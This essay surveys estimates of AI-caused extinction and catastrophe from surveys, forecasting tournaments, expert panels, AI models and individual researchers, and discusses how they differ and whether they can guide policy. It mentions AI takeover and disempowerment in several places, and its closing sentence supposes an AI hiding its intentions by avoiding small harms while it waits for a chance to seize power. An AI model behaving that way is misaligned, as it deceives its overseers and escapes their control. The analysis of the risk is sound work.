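Some newer surveys reached people who were already worried. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who work on preventing extinction are not typical of AI researchers. At a public event at Harvard, the average answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before the talks began, but an audience that comes to hear about extinction doesn't represent the public.

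*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a late-2025 study of a broader group of 272 AI experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which helps explain why the findings sound far more alarming than the AI Impacts results.

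*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference that someone could hold even if they thought the risk was only 2%.

### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

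The superforecasters' median chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and their median for extinction was 0.38%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors.

The institute later arranged a longer discussion among 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues note that the two groups' views converged little over months of structured argument.

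The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's views in May and June 2026 on an AI-caused catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In September the institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median answers.

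| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. AI is already well beyond the slow scenario in mathematics, but robots struggle with household chores and are far from the rapid scenario.

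The AI models' higher figures deserve attention because AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual questions. The models' answers for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Because the models were trained on human writing, including many arguments about AI risk, their answers are not independent evidence.

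### Personal estimates

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was still at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

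Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. Most news reports quoted a sentence that leaves out that condition. If he meant the 10% to apply only without proper safeguards, his overall estimate would be lower, because companies might put them in place.

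Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, went further in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), giving "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise. He chose it partly because researchers have not settled several basic questions about AI safety, and he doubts they will in time.

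Uncertainty can lead to a figure far from 50%. Suppose six independent things could go wrong, each with an even chance. If all six must go wrong to kill everyone, the risk is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If any one is enough, the risk is about 98%. Irving's figure therefore depends on how he thinks the unsettled questions fit together, as well as on how unsure he is about each.

Other well-known researchers have issued warnings without committing to a number. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

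### Why the numbers cannot simply be compared

| Whose estimate | Event | Time limit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | More than 10% of people killed | 2100 | 5% |
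| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Everyone killed | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone killed | None, but decided within 2–10 years | About 50% |

The two 5% figures cover different outcomes, so they are not evidence of agreement. The 2026 panel's figure includes a war caused by AI that killed a billion people, even though humanity would probably recover. The AI Impacts figure includes a permanent AI takeover that killed no one, which the panel's figure leaves out.

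One person's estimates of the risk of extinction and of disempowerment can differ greatly. Someone who gives AI takeover a 36% chance, and thinks one takeover in four would kill everyone, could truthfully report a 36% risk of disempowerment or a 9% risk of extinction.

Forecasts can also differ because one assumes that superintelligence arrives and another doesn't. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the overall risk from it is 10%. One forecaster could report the 20% and another the 10% without disagreeing. Carlsmith's estimates are also hard to compare with the others because they cover only one route to catastrophe by 2070.

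Estimates can also change meaning as people repeat them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Forecasting Research Institute described his view as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades when it introduced its AI forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for Hinton to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, but notes that many experts give no time limit and that "doom" means different things to different people.

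### A yearly danger or a single transition

Converting an estimate from one time limit to another requires an assumption about how long the danger lasts. Take a 10% risk over ten years. If the yearly risk stays constant, humanity has a 90% chance of getting through each decade, so the risk over fifty years is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

But if the whole danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence, and that happens within the ten years, the risk over fifty years is still about 10%, because the danger is over once people get through it safely. The risk in each decade might also fall gradually, for instance by halving from one to the next.

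| How the risk changes | 10 years | 46 years (a 31-year-old's remaining life) | 50 years | 74 years (a newborn's life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 10% | 38% | 41% | 54% |
| Halves each decade | 10% | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| One transition in the next ten years | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Irving clearly has a single transition in mind, since he expects the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a single transition in mind, since they fear researchers may get only one try. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would permanently destroy humanity's potential, but one with the right goals could protect people from later dangers. A constant yearly risk makes more sense to people who worry mainly about misuse, accidents and robot-backed coups, since surviving one of these does little to prevent the next.

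The 2026 panel gave forecasts for three dates. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.07% until 2030, 0.09% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.06% after that. The risk may look roughly constant only because the experts are unsure when a transition will happen. For example, if a transition carried a 10% risk and was equally likely to fall in any of the next five decades, it would add 2 percentage points in each decade, but the total could never exceed 10%.

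The AI models' forecasts imply a clearer peak in annual risk, at about 0.29% between 2031 and 2050, compared with 0.11% before and 0.14% after. Half of the total risk still falls after 2050, so the forecasts do not confine the danger to a single transition in the next few years.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of it, the experts had on average given the actual results a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

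The 2025 expert panel made a similar mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared less than a year later. A 60% chance over 15 years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, so the panel's forecast implied that such an early success was unlikely.

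Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

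In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't support a simple rule that people who underestimate AI also underestimate the danger. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts had been even more over-optimistic about green technology than the superforecasters.

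Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly right. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But their accuracy on the next year's test scores does not show that they are right about extinction.

A forecast of catastrophe combines a prediction of how capable AI will become with a judgement about what would happen then. The forecasting record mainly tests the prediction of capability. When the tournament's superforecasters were told to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction more than fourfold, to about 1%. The 2026 experts' figure for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

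Correcting the mistakes about AI progress should therefore raise the lowest estimates several times over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that both groups had already raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before May 2026. But a fivefold increase would raise 0.38% only to 1.9%, far below Irving's 50%. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about whether people could control very capable AI, which no test of AI progress can settle.

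### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can use well-tested physics to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and there is no comparable theory of how it would happen. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which can look more scientific than it is when expressed as a number.

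Such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is presented. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one presentation and 1 in 15 million with another. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but the tournament may have influenced its participants by giving them a list of earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

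The estimates also can't be checked quickly against experience. Humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the decade if Hubinger's 10% estimate is right, and a 99.9% chance if the risk is only 0.1%. Survival until 2036 would therefore be only weak evidence against his estimate, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to assess it.

The economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging such figures even starts useful conversations. In *The problem with P(doom)*, he recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask what kind of machines would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped the company foresee laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the risk was exactly 10% would still not know whether to worry more about misaligned AI or a robot-backed coup.

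The main reply is that governments have to act before anyone can measure the risk. A government that does nothing because the estimates are unreliable is still acting as though the risk were small. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) is unsure how worried to be but supports more research on AI safety. He notes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

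A decision often needs only a rough probability. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but delay new medicines, at a cost of one million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the rule saves more lives than it costs, on average, whenever the risk p satisfies

p × 0.1 × 8.2 billion > 1 million

That is true for any risk above about 0.12%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% and Irving's 50% both support the rule. If the rule led to 100 million deaths instead, the risk would have to exceed 12% to justify it, and the choice would depend on whose estimate was right. The calculation also requires knowing how much the rule would reduce the risk, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

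The philosopher David Thorstad thinks prominent estimates of existential risk rest on weak evidence. He also argues that even if a high estimate is correct, prevention may not be overwhelmingly valuable. If humanity faced a constant 20% risk every century, it could expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that only to five, because the later dangers would remain. Preventing a catastrophe now saves the very long-term future only if the risk later falls, as people who expect a single transition believe it will. Thorstad's argument weakens the case based on distant generations much more than the case based on the eight billion people alive today, because their deaths would be just as terrible even if later risks stayed high.

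Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 5% or 50% as a measurement. The estimates still justify precautions that require little sacrifice, because even most of the low ones are high for a danger this severe. But they are too uncertain to settle whether the world should make very large sacrifices, such as giving up advanced AI for decades.

Smaller disasters could provide better evidence. The 2026 experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035, a forecast people can check within nine years. But small disasters would be better evidence about accidents and misuse than about takeover, because an AI waiting for a real chance to seize power would have good reason not to cause any.
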